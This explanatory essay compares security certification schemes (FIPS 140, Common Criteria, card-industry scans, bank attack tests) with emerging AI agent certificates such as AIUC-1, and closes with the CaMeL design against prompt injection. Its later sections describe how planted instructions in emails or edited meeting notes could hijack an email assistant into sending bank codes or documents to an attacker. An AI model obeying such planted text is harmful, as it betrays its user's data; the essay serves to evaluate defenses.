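NIST, the US standards agency that runs the FIPS program jointly with Canada, replied that the flaw seemed to be in the software authorizing decryption, not in the module it had certified. Version 1.25 of SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy*, which may postdate the attack, shows how a vendor can draw such a boundary. It excludes all files on the drive's emulated CD because they "cannot lead to a compromise of the module's security". That is true if the drive checks the password itself. But NVD's *CVE-2010-0224 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, confirms that SanDisk's drives relied on a program on the computer to check it.

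One of the SanDisk models also had a Common Criteria certificate, issued less than three months before SySS reported the flaw. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) limits the evaluation to the drive's circuit board. It states that the drive itself compares the password with a stored one, which contradicts the later US entry. The flaw was in the login, but the report states that the evaluators could not test the login and logout functions through the drive's programming interface because their software kit was written for older hardware. They may have tested the login in some other way, and it is unclear whether the drives that SySS opened ran the same firmware. The certifiers' advice to buyers included ordering the drives in multiples of 20, so that the sealed cartons would reveal tampering during delivery.

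The certificates remained valid after the discovery, at least for a while. Route Fifty reported in January 2010 that nobody had revoked the FIPS certificates, and sec-certs, a database of certified products, lists the Common Criteria certificate as valid until August 2011. The vendors reacted faster. Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim released software updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*.

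In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier puts much of the blame on how buyers read certificates. They assume, in his words, "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." NIST's reply was probably accurate about the module, but someone who loses a drive needs the whole product to keep the data secret.

A stricter evaluation does not help if it leaves out the part that is attacked. Murdoch and colleagues describe the IBM 4758, a device that stores banks' cryptographic keys. It earned the highest FIPS 140 level for its defenses against physical tampering, which included layers of sensor mesh and an X-ray detector. The evaluation left out the software that decided which operations a bank employee could perform. This software would export a strong 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key, so that no single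 employee could read it. However, the software also handled weak 56-bit keys, and it did not check that the two halves of a 112-bit key belonged together. Without any physical tampering, an attacker could have the device generate two weak keys, find each by trying all the possibilities, and join them into a 112-bit key that the attacker knew. The device would then export its other keys encrypted under that one. In 2001, the search for the two weak keys took two days.

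Similarly, an evaluation of only the email assistant's model would leave out the software that gives it emails and runs its tool calls.

### Attacks the evaluators missed

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports, computers and login tokens. Researchers have found two serious flaws in its certified cryptographic software, both in the kind of component the certificates were supposed to cover.

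The first flaw, ROCA, became public in October 2017. An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes. Their product is public, and the security of the key depends on how hard it is to work out the primes from the product. Infineon's software generated primes by a shortcut that gave them all the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a vary from key to key. This leaves far fewer possible primes than the length of the key suggests. An attacker needs only the public key to exploit this, with no access to the chip.

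The cost of breaking a key depends on its length. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, estimated that with 1,000 rented machines, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and $76, and a 2,048-bit key at most 17 days and $40,300. The average cost is half that. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, worked out an attack from the limited first announcement, which showed how little information an attacker needs.

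The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at level EAL5+ of Common Criteria, according to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that found it. (Evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, run from 1 to 7 and mostly describe how thorough the evaluation was.) Some obvious tests could not have found the flaw. The keys would be weak even if the chips' random number generator worked perfectly. Each key also encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a test that compared outputs with known right answers would have passed. Finding the flaw required checking whether the primes had a structure that an attacker could exploit.

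The second flaw, EUCLEAK, is a side channel, a physical effect of the chip's work that leaks a secret. When the chip signs a message, one step takes slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. An attacker who has the device in hand can measure its electromagnetic emissions during that step, work out the number, and use it to calculate the signing key. The attacker can then clone a login token such as a YubiKey. Roche describes in *EUCLEAK* how he prepared on a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip, on which he could run his own code. The stranger who subscribes to the email assistant prepares in much the same way, by practicing on it.

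That practice card received its EAL5+ certificate in 2018, the year after ROCA, and used version 1.02.013 of Infineon's library, the version in which ROCA had been found. ROCA affects RSA key generation and the second flaw affects ECDSA signing, so a search prompted by ROCA might not have found the second flaw.

Evaluators missed EUCLEAK in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips and software between 2010 and 2024, according to an estimate by Roche quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2024). All were at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators attack the product themselves. But they were not 80 independent tests, because they covered closely related chips and the same library, and the evaluators probably looked for similar attacks.

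EUCLEAK is also less dangerous than it may sound. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* notes that an attacker may also need the victim's password or PIN, and that the flaw has a severity score of 4.9 out of 10. Token theft is a real risk for a diplomat, but most people use tokens to stop criminals on the internet, who cannot measure a token's emissions. Infineon has since fixed the flaw. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) reports that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

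### Assessors who let products pass

*Thinking inside the box* describes two British card terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, that passed Visa's security evaluation without meeting one of its clear requirements. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought them online for under $20 each. The requirement was that a terminal meet at least one of four conditions: (1) defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a device to steal PINs would (2) cost more than $25,000, (3) take more than ten hours or (4) be detected.

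Drimer and colleagues tapped the line between the customer's card and the terminal's processor. They used a bent paperclip on the Ingenico, where a compartment at the back hid the tap, and a needle through a small drilled hole on the Dione. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. The line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, which was enough for a criminal to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC program, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they read.

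The boundary was part of the problem here too. The terminals guarded the banks' own keys fairly well, and an industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that each module of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice. But nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the whole system. British banks had also chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. That choice made the line inside the terminal critical, which an engineer who looked only at the terminal could easily miss.

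Drimer and colleagues suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirement. They describe a thin circuit that a criminal could leave in the card slot to bypass all the tamper protection, though they had not built one. If they are right, a rigorous laboratory would have had to fail every such terminal, and no vendor would have wanted to pay for that result.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the assessors directly. Online shops that handle card data have to pass a remote security scan every quarter, usually by a company approved by the card industry's standards council. The researchers built a working shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle find, and ordered scans from six companies. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanner required, until the shop passed.

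| Scanner | Price | On the approved list? | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (shared technology) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws, and price was a poor guide to quality. None detected either of the two login pages that were open to SQL injection, although each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, at least some of which tested for such flaws. Scanners also let some flaws pass after finding them. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix.

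Better attack software would help with the login pages, but the scanners already had enough information to fail the shop over its database.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 tests that were safe for live websites on 1,203 real online shops, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have barred them from certification. This is weaker evidence about the assessors, because the researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, as banks require, but did not confirm it. The most common disqualifying flaw, found in 63% of shops, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether they had been altered, which is less urgent than an open database.

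The scanning companies themselves must pass a test on a flawed website before the council approves them. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test sites so that companies cannot memorize the flaws.

### What happens when the vendor pays

The Ware Report recommended that the authority responsible for a system have experts test it on the authority's behalf. At first, the US National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, the vendor now chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster. Laboratories with high standards have complained to the researchers about losing business.

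In both schemes, a government body grants the certificate on the basis of the laboratory's report, and it can withdraw the license of a laboratory that does poor work. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case of such a withdrawal. Drimer and colleagues suspect that agencies hesitate because a withdrawal would undermine confidence in the whole system. The card industry's council appears to be stricter with its scanning companies, since it told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns them or removes them from the list after customers complain.

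The Ingenico terminal never went through the government check. Its evaluation used Common Criteria methods, but APACS, the British banks' trade association, approved the result on the basis of a secret report by a laboratory that APACS refused to name. GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, explained that the terminal was outside its oversight because it was "evaluated" but not "certified". GCHQ did not object to vendors using the word "evaluated", though few shopkeepers would notice the difference.

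APACS disputed the researchers' assessment of the risk, saying that tampering was harder than they described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals in Britain had been compromised. Murdoch and colleagues later wrote that criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico terminal before the research came out.

The people who relied on these terminals had no say in the evaluation. Merchants bought terminals from a list approved by the banks, and cardholders typed their PINs into them. When money disappeared, banks often accused the customer of carelessness or fraud, and cited certification in court as evidence that their system was secure. A certificate therefore helped the bank even if the evaluation was poor. Economists call it moral hazard when the party that controls a risk does not bear the losses.

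Drimer and colleagues proposed changing the incentives by paying outsiders who find flaws in certified equipment $10,000 per flaw at level EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The government bodies that license the laboratories would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money. The sums would also give buyers a rough idea of how much effort a product had withstood. But a body that has to pay for every flaw has a reason to dispute whether a finding counts.

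### Products that change after the test

A certificate covers specific versions of a product. The Australian report on the SanDisk drive covers two firmware versions and warns that installing any other takes the drive outside the evaluated configuration. The owner may therefore have to choose between the version the laboratory tested and a newer one that fixes a flaw. Common Criteria eases this problem with certificate maintenance, which extends a certificate to a slightly changed product after a review of the changes instead of a full new evaluation. Infineon's affected products went through almost 30 of these reviews, by Roche's count, in addition to the 80 evaluations. Such a review is unlikely to find a flaw in the part of the product that stayed the same.

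In all four cases, the flaws were already in the products when the assessors tested them, and Infineon's went through many rounds of testing, so outdated certificates were not the main problem. But the world around a product also changes. The Ware Report called for three kinds of certification: of the design, of each installation in its actual surroundings, and again at intervals. Murdoch and colleagues class FIPS 140 and Common Criteria as design certification only, and suggest that evidence of a new criminal technique should also trigger a new evaluation.

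### How Common Criteria rates attacks

Common Criteria goes beyond a checklist by including a vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, study the product's design and then try to break the product. At the higher levels, they also read source code and use what they learn to plan further attacks, so they can adapt as a real attacker would.

The evaluators score every attack they find by how hard it is to carry out. The general version of the scale, in the Common Criteria evaluation manual, adds up points for five factors.

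| Factor | Least demanding | In between | Most demanding |
| - | - | - | - |
| Time | A day or less: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

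A product passes at the lowest level if every workable attack the evaluators find scores at least 10 points. The highest level requires at least 25. Smart cards have their own version of the scale, which scores the work of finding an attack separately from that of carrying it out.

Payment terminals also have different rules, but the paperclip attack shows how the general scale works. Suppose the attack took a month of preparation (4 points) by someone proficient but not expert (3), with public information (0), easy access to a terminal (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 8, and the terminal would fail at every level. The scale replaces a vague claim of security with a rough estimate of what an attacker would need. A buyer who knows the level can ask whether the attackers they worry about have more time, skill or equipment than that.

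The score can also fall after the certificate is issued. An attack that takes an expert (6) more than six months (19) to develop scores 25, so a product with that flaw can pass at the highest level even if the evaluators know about it. If the expert then publishes the method, a proficient programmer (3) might need only a week (1), which brings the score to 4. The product is now easy to attack even though it was certified correctly under the rules. ROCA, for example, became easier to exploit once its discoverers had explained it.

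The scale also covers only attacks that the evaluators think of. They examined Infineon's chips at the levels meant for strong attackers but missed EUCLEAK for 14 years. Such an evaluation is better evidence than a fixed suite because someone skilled has tried to break the product. How much better it is depends on the evaluator, and the certificate usually includes little information about how long the evaluator tried.

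### Attack tests on European banks

European financial supervisors go further and have attackers test banks' live systems. The European Central Bank published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo such tests, generally at least every three years. The law calls this threat-led penetration testing.

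A test starts with a report on the criminal or state-backed groups likely to attack the firm, their methods and what they would want. A team of hired attackers turns the report into scenarios and spends at least 12 weeks attacking the firm's live systems and the people who run them. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the attackers get stuck, the firm can give them a limited advantage, such as an ordinary employee's access, so that the test also covers what happens after a first break-in. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs.

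This avoids several of the earlier failures. The test covers the services that matter to the firm's customers rather than one component, and the attackers can change their approach when something fails. The firm still pays the testers, but it has less to gain from choosing lenient ones because the test has no pass mark. At the end, the supervisor confirms only that the test followed the rules, so a bank whose attackers reached every target can receive the same confirmation as a bank that caught them in the first week.

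These features also make it hard to turn the method into a label for buyers. The findings stay confidential because criminals could use them, and firms' results can't be compared because each firm faced different scenarios. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether tested banks suffer fewer breaches. A 12-week test is also expensive, which is one reason the law reserves it for firms whose failure could do widespread damage.

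### The missing comparison

Certification may still help, even though certified drives and terminals have been broken. Finding out would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, which researchers rarely do. Breaking certified products also makes a better story, so researchers may attack more of them.

Uncertified products have such flaws too. In *Programmed Insecurity*, Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011) describe another encrypted drive that SySS opened, the ThumbDrive CRYPTO, for which they mention no certificate. A program on the owner's computer again checked the password, and the drive also stored the password together with the key needed to decode it. This one example doesn't show how common such flaws are among certified or uncertified products. In *Attacking Encrypted USB Keys The Hard(ware) Way* (Picod, 2017), researchers attacked a range of encrypted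 drives and found that their security varied greatly. The researchers still consider certification important, partly because it makes vendors disclose some of their cryptographic design, which helps outside auditors, but they found that it leaves out many areas.

The deliberately flawed shop allows something closer to a comparison, because Rahaman and colleagues recorded its condition before and after certification. They had to remove 4 of the 29 detectable flaws to pass the least strict scanner and 22 to pass the strictest, so every certification left the shop safer. The four approved scanners also left fewer flaws than the two unapproved ones, though Rahaman and colleagues rightly consider the sample too small to show that approval makes a difference. The improvement could still do little to stop a determined attacker, since both open login pages remained after all six certifications and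 either might be enough to break in.

Certification has a better reputation in fields without an attacker than in computer security. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) records a panelist's view of an early US security scheme, the Orange Book: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." The same workshop pointed to aviation, where the US regulator has long certified software, as a source of lessons. Aircraft software has to cope with storms and broken sensors, while secure software has to withstand attackers who can study a certificate to find out what it leaves out.

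### Do Cyber Essentials holders have fewer incidents?

The most impressive figure in favor of certification is the UK government's report that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Cyber Essentials, a government scheme launched in 2014, has a fixed list of five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on technical checks.

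The figure compares two groups of organizations that may have differed from the start. A company that applies for a certificate is probably more careful about security than one that doesn't, and might have made fewer claims anyway. If 5 in 100 uncertified organizations make a claim each year, a rate 92% lower is 0.4 in 100. If the certified organizations' greater care would have kept their rate to 1.25 in 100 without the scheme, then the scheme reduced it by 68%. For selection to explain the whole difference, the organizations that chose certification would have to have been 12.5 times less likely to claim before they adopted the controls, which seems a large difference for carefulness alone to produce.

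The insurance could add to the difference. Small UK organizations that certify their whole business can receive a limited cyber insurance policy with the certificate. Some may never have wanted the policy or may forget they have it, while an uncertified company usually buys one because it expects to need it. If the 92% includes the free policies, it partly reflects who holds insurance and who remembers to claim. Other biases work in the opposite direction. Some organizations get certified because a government contract requires it or because they have just been attacked, and they may be at higher risk than average.

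A more convincing study would compare organizations of the same size, industry and insurance cover, or follow the same organizations before and after certification. Better still, the government could offer free certification to a random selection of applicants, then count incidents among those selected and those not selected. Until such a study is done, the 92% is reasonable evidence that the controls help, but a poor estimate of how much they help.

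A fixed list might work here because many criminals who attack small companies scan the internet for machines that lack an update or have a weak password, and move on when they don't find one. Their attacks are close to static, so closing the common openings stops many of them. Some may attack an uncertified company instead, in which case certificate holders make fewer insurance claims without an equal fall in crime overall. An attacker who wants one particular user's bank codes can't switch targets, and would look for an opening that the list doesn't cover.

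## What do the agent certificates now on offer require?

The makers of AI agents can now buy a certificate for their products. The most prominent is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). Companies with certified agents include Cursor and Harvey, according to KPMG, which has a certificate of its own. BlackLine, which makes financial software, announced its certification in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

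According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a review of the business risks of AI agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used audit of general controls at service companies.

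Some claims for the certificate are strong. In BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification*, the security chief of UiPath, an automation company, calls the certificate independent validation that UiPath's agents "resist sophisticated attacks". An AIUC co-founder, quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), says auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Whether the certificate supports these claims depends on how AIUC attacks the agents.

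### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. Many concern policies and procedures, such as a plan for what to do when the AI fails. Others require testing the system by attacking it. AIUC-1's *Security*, an unofficial summary, describes requirement B001 as quarterly red-teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf) that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). An outside party must run these tests, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also gives the interval as at least every three months.

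Two further requirements, D003 and D004, concern tool calls. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), illustrates them with an agent that issues refunds. D003 requires the agent's owner to restrict which payment tools the agent can use, limit its transactions and record every call. D004 requires a tester to try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

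D004 covers something close to what an attacker would want from the email assistant. But the tester could pose as the user (direct prompt injection) or plant instructions in an email (indirect prompt injection), and these test different things. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, lists prompt injection among the tested risks in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) but doesn't separate direct from indirect. AIUC knows about the indirect kind, since its submission recommends controls against manipulation through external content.

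### Who runs the tests

Certification takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps close them. It then tests the agent for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that the auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

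AIUC tests the agent in production, so the test can find flaws in the software around the model as well as in the model itself. The certifiers of the encrypted USB drives looked at only one component, so they missed a flaw in the software around it.

AIUC helps to repair the agent before testing it, which is less reassuring. The company seeking the certificate gets advice from the people who will test its agent, and may end up fixing mainly the problems the test covers, although AIUC could also use what it learns about the safeguards to write better attacks. The schedule leaves little time for a long attack. In the European tests of banks, the attack phase alone lasts at least 12 weeks.

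### Do the attacks adapt to the agent?

According to Sensiba, the agent must face "thousands of adversarial prompts" before certification. *AIUC-1*, an unofficial reference page on ai-era.pages.dev, lists more than 2,000 risk scenarios for UiPath. How informative such a number is depends on how AIUC uses the prompts.

Suppose AIUC tries 2,000 different situations once each, divided equally among the five risks that Schellman lists, so that 400 concern prompt injection. If the agent passes all 400, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on its failure rate for such prompts, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The email assistant's fixed suite is smaller but has the same weakness.

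Now suppose AIUC chooses 100 goals and makes 20 attempts at each, rewriting the attack after every failure. That also takes 2,000 prompts, but a clean result would mean the agent had withstood 100 adaptive campaigns.

The public descriptions do not show whether AIUC's testing is closer to a prepared library of attacks or to an adaptive attacker. Terms such as "scenarios" and "prompts" fit a prepared library, but an adaptive attacker also produces prompts. One hint of adaptation comes from an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded with two AIUC staff members. It covers both black-box tests, where the tester sees only the agent's behavior, and white-box tests, where the tester can inspect its workings. With white-box access, AIUC could tailor attacks to an agent's safeguards. It is unclear whether it does so for every certificate, how many attempts it makes at each goal, or whether skilled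 people take part.

The pass mark is also unclear. Sensiba describes AIUC-1 as a way to find out how severely an agent fails when its safeguards don't work. That suggests an agent may fail some tests and still receive a certificate. This would be reasonable for minor failures, but it makes it important for buyers to see the results.

If most of the attacks do come from a library, companies can practice for them. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* advertises an open-source kit of 209 security tests and claims to cover the standard's entire security area. Practicing with the kit will probably lead a company to fix some real faults, but if AIUC's attacks resemble the kit's, it will also inflate the agent's results in the certification test.

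### Retests and changes to the agent

Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year. This schedule should catch many regressions, and it is far more frequent than that of European banks, which can usually go three years between tests. The standard also changes every quarter. The update for the second quarter of 2026 covered agents' permissions, third-party risk and the security of the Model Context Protocol.

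The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. It is unclear what happens to a certificate if an agent fails a quarterly test.

A certified agent can change between quarterly tests. Suppose the company behind the email assistant replaces GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro the day after a test. Attackers in Security Arena beat Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly twice as often as they beat GPT-5.4, so the assistant could keep its certificate for months while being easier to hijack than the version AIUC tested.

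AIUC recognizes this problem in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It recommends that banks reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory, and also when the threat changes or someone discovers a new capability. It argues that a bank can usually limit the reassessment to the parts that the change affects, if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected. That would be hard to show for a new model, because every other safeguard has to deal with the model's decisions. It is unclear whether AIUC-1 requires certified companies to reassess their agents in the same cases.

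### Zeltser's criticisms

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. But he points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify an assistant that only summarizes email, then advertise the certificate alongside a second assistant that sends email.

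In its submission, AIUC defines an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment is properly controlled, and that the assessment record should identify the configuration it covers. If every certificate identified that configuration, buyers could at least see what the vendor had left out.

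The vendor also chooses its auditor, as in older certification schemes, and more auditors are becoming available. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the part of the audit that covers policies and operational controls. Zeltser worries that auditors who compete for repeat business will look less closely. Schellman answers that it works only as an assessor, not a consultant, so it has nothing else to sell the client. That removes one conflict of interest, but an assessor would still want to be hired again. AIUC also runs the attacks itself, so even a strict auditor can do little if they are weak.

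Zeltser's most serious concern is therefore that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debt. Those agencies' inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), AIUC modeled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of the largest of those agencies.

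### Does the insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if the agents they certified caused losses. They issued their first policy for an agent in February 2026, to the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. It covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations.

This argument is good but incomplete. A laboratory that certifies a weak payment terminal normally pays nothing when a criminal breaks into it, whereas an insurer has to pay claims. But traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and AIUC's share of a loss is not public. If that share is small, AIUC could earn more by certifying many agents than it would lose on the weak ones.

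An insurer also cares mainly about its total losses. It can profitably insure an agent that a determined attacker could hijack, as long as few attackers try and the policy caps the payout. But a user cares whether an attacker can steal their own bank codes. Claims also arrive slowly, so few claims in the first year could mean either that the certified agents are robust or that criminals have not yet targeted them.

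AIUC could eventually use insurance claims to check whether agents that did badly in its tests caused more losses than agents that did well. Few of the older certification schemes have produced such evidence. AIUC has a commercial reason to collect it, though not necessarily to publish it.

### Article 15 and the draft European standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the article would cover a recruiter's CV-scoring model but probably not the email assistant. Covered systems must be resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the article sets no attack budget or maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyzes these duties partly to inform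 the benchmarks and measurement methods that the article calls for.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted prEN 18282 to cover the article's cybersecurity duties and sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. They plan to publish it on January 12, 2027, so it is still a draft in December 2026. Companies that follow the finished standard will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

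The CEN-CENELEC draft whose title begins *Artificial intelligence* defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Its chapter on testing has headings for adversarial tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and the events that call for a new test. These are the right subjects, and a company that has to state what its attacker knows has begun to write a threat model. But the headings don't show whether the attacks must adapt or how many attempts the attacker gets, and the free sample stops before this chapter. The chapter is only about three pages long, so it probably leaves much of the detail to the company.

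The draft also lets a company replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. That flexibility makes sense while methods change so quickly, but two companies could run very different tests and both conform. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary software security to other standards. A hijacking often involves both kinds of weakness, as when a planted instruction causes the model to try to send a file and a loose permission rule allows it. Testers who apply the standards separately could miss the combination.

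### NIST's initiative

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It is not yet clear what testing the resulting standards will require. If they mainly cover how agents identify themselves and exchange messages, testing for compliance will be another check of format.

NIST's own research suggests a more demanding kind of test. In its article on the Gray Swan competition, NIST recommends such competitions for finding out what dedicated adversaries can do, especially as models become more resistant to known static attacks. NIST also expects to receive the participants' attack strategies, which would help it design stronger tests.

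### The schemes compared

The table also includes Accenture's functionality certificate, which requires an agent and its guardrails to pass a curated set of prompts. "Unknown" means the public descriptions discussed here do not settle the point.

| | AIUC-1 | Accenture's functionality certificate | prEN 18282 (draft) | NIST initiative |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Object certified | A deployed agent that the vendor selects | An agent and its guardrails | None directly; sets requirements for high-risk AI systems | Unknown |
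| Threat model | Includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning; attacker's knowledge unknown | A hostile user, in the published examples | Covers attacker knowledge; details unknown | Unknown |
| Adaptive attacks | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attack budget | Thousands of prompts in total; attempts per goal unknown | A fixed set of prompts; size unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human attackers | Unknown | No live attackers described | Covers red-teaming; human role unknown | Unknown |
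| Retesting | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Unknown | After certain events; details unknown | Unknown |
| Published results | Companies announce certificates; publication of attack success rates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

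## Can safety be shown by design instead of by attack?

Most defenses tested so far try to keep an attacker from fooling the model. The alternative is to assume that some attacker will succeed, and to limit what a fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

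The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold a permission. If the email assistant can read the inbox but has no tool for sending mail, no planted message can make it email a bank code to a stranger. An assessor can confirm this from the list of tools and account permissions, without trying any attacks. But without the sending tool, the assistant also can't answer messages, which the user wanted it to do, so more elaborate designs keep the tool and control how the assistant uses it.

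### How CaMeL forwards a document

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and others, 2025). *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models: a privileged model that plans the work and never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and tags every piece of data. According to *ToolFence* (2026), the tags record where the data came from and who may read it.

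Suppose the user asks the email assistant to forward the document that Dana requested in Monday's meeting, and adds that Dana's address is in the meeting notes. With CaMeL, the assistant would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the document's name and Dana's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and tags their contents as coming from a file that other people can edit.
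3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address, which keep the tag.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own tags.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that the developers wrote beforehand. One rule might allow a document to go only to an address the user typed or to someone who already has access to it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

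Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An instruction to search the inbox for bank codes achieves nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. A cleverer attacker replaces Dana's address with their own. The program then runs as planned and tries to send the document to the attacker, and only the rule in the last step prevents the theft. A plan fixed in advance therefore also needs rules about data.

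### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, states that the plan guarantees untrusted data cannot add a branch, though the data can influence which branch the agent takes. The rules also guarantee that data with a given tag never reaches a tool call that they forbid for it.

Both guarantees hold for any wording and any number of attempts, which no amount of attack testing could establish. They would also hold if the model were changed. But they depend on the privileged model seeing only trusted text, because an attacker whose text it sees can influence the plan it writes. *PACE* (2026) points out that in some deployments the privileged model also sees descriptions written by attackers. A user can cause the same problem by pasting a stranger's text into a request, since CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted.

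### What it leaves open

The rules can be wrong. If the developers decide that addresses in meeting notes are trustworthy, CaMeL will follow that rule and send Dana's document to the attacker.

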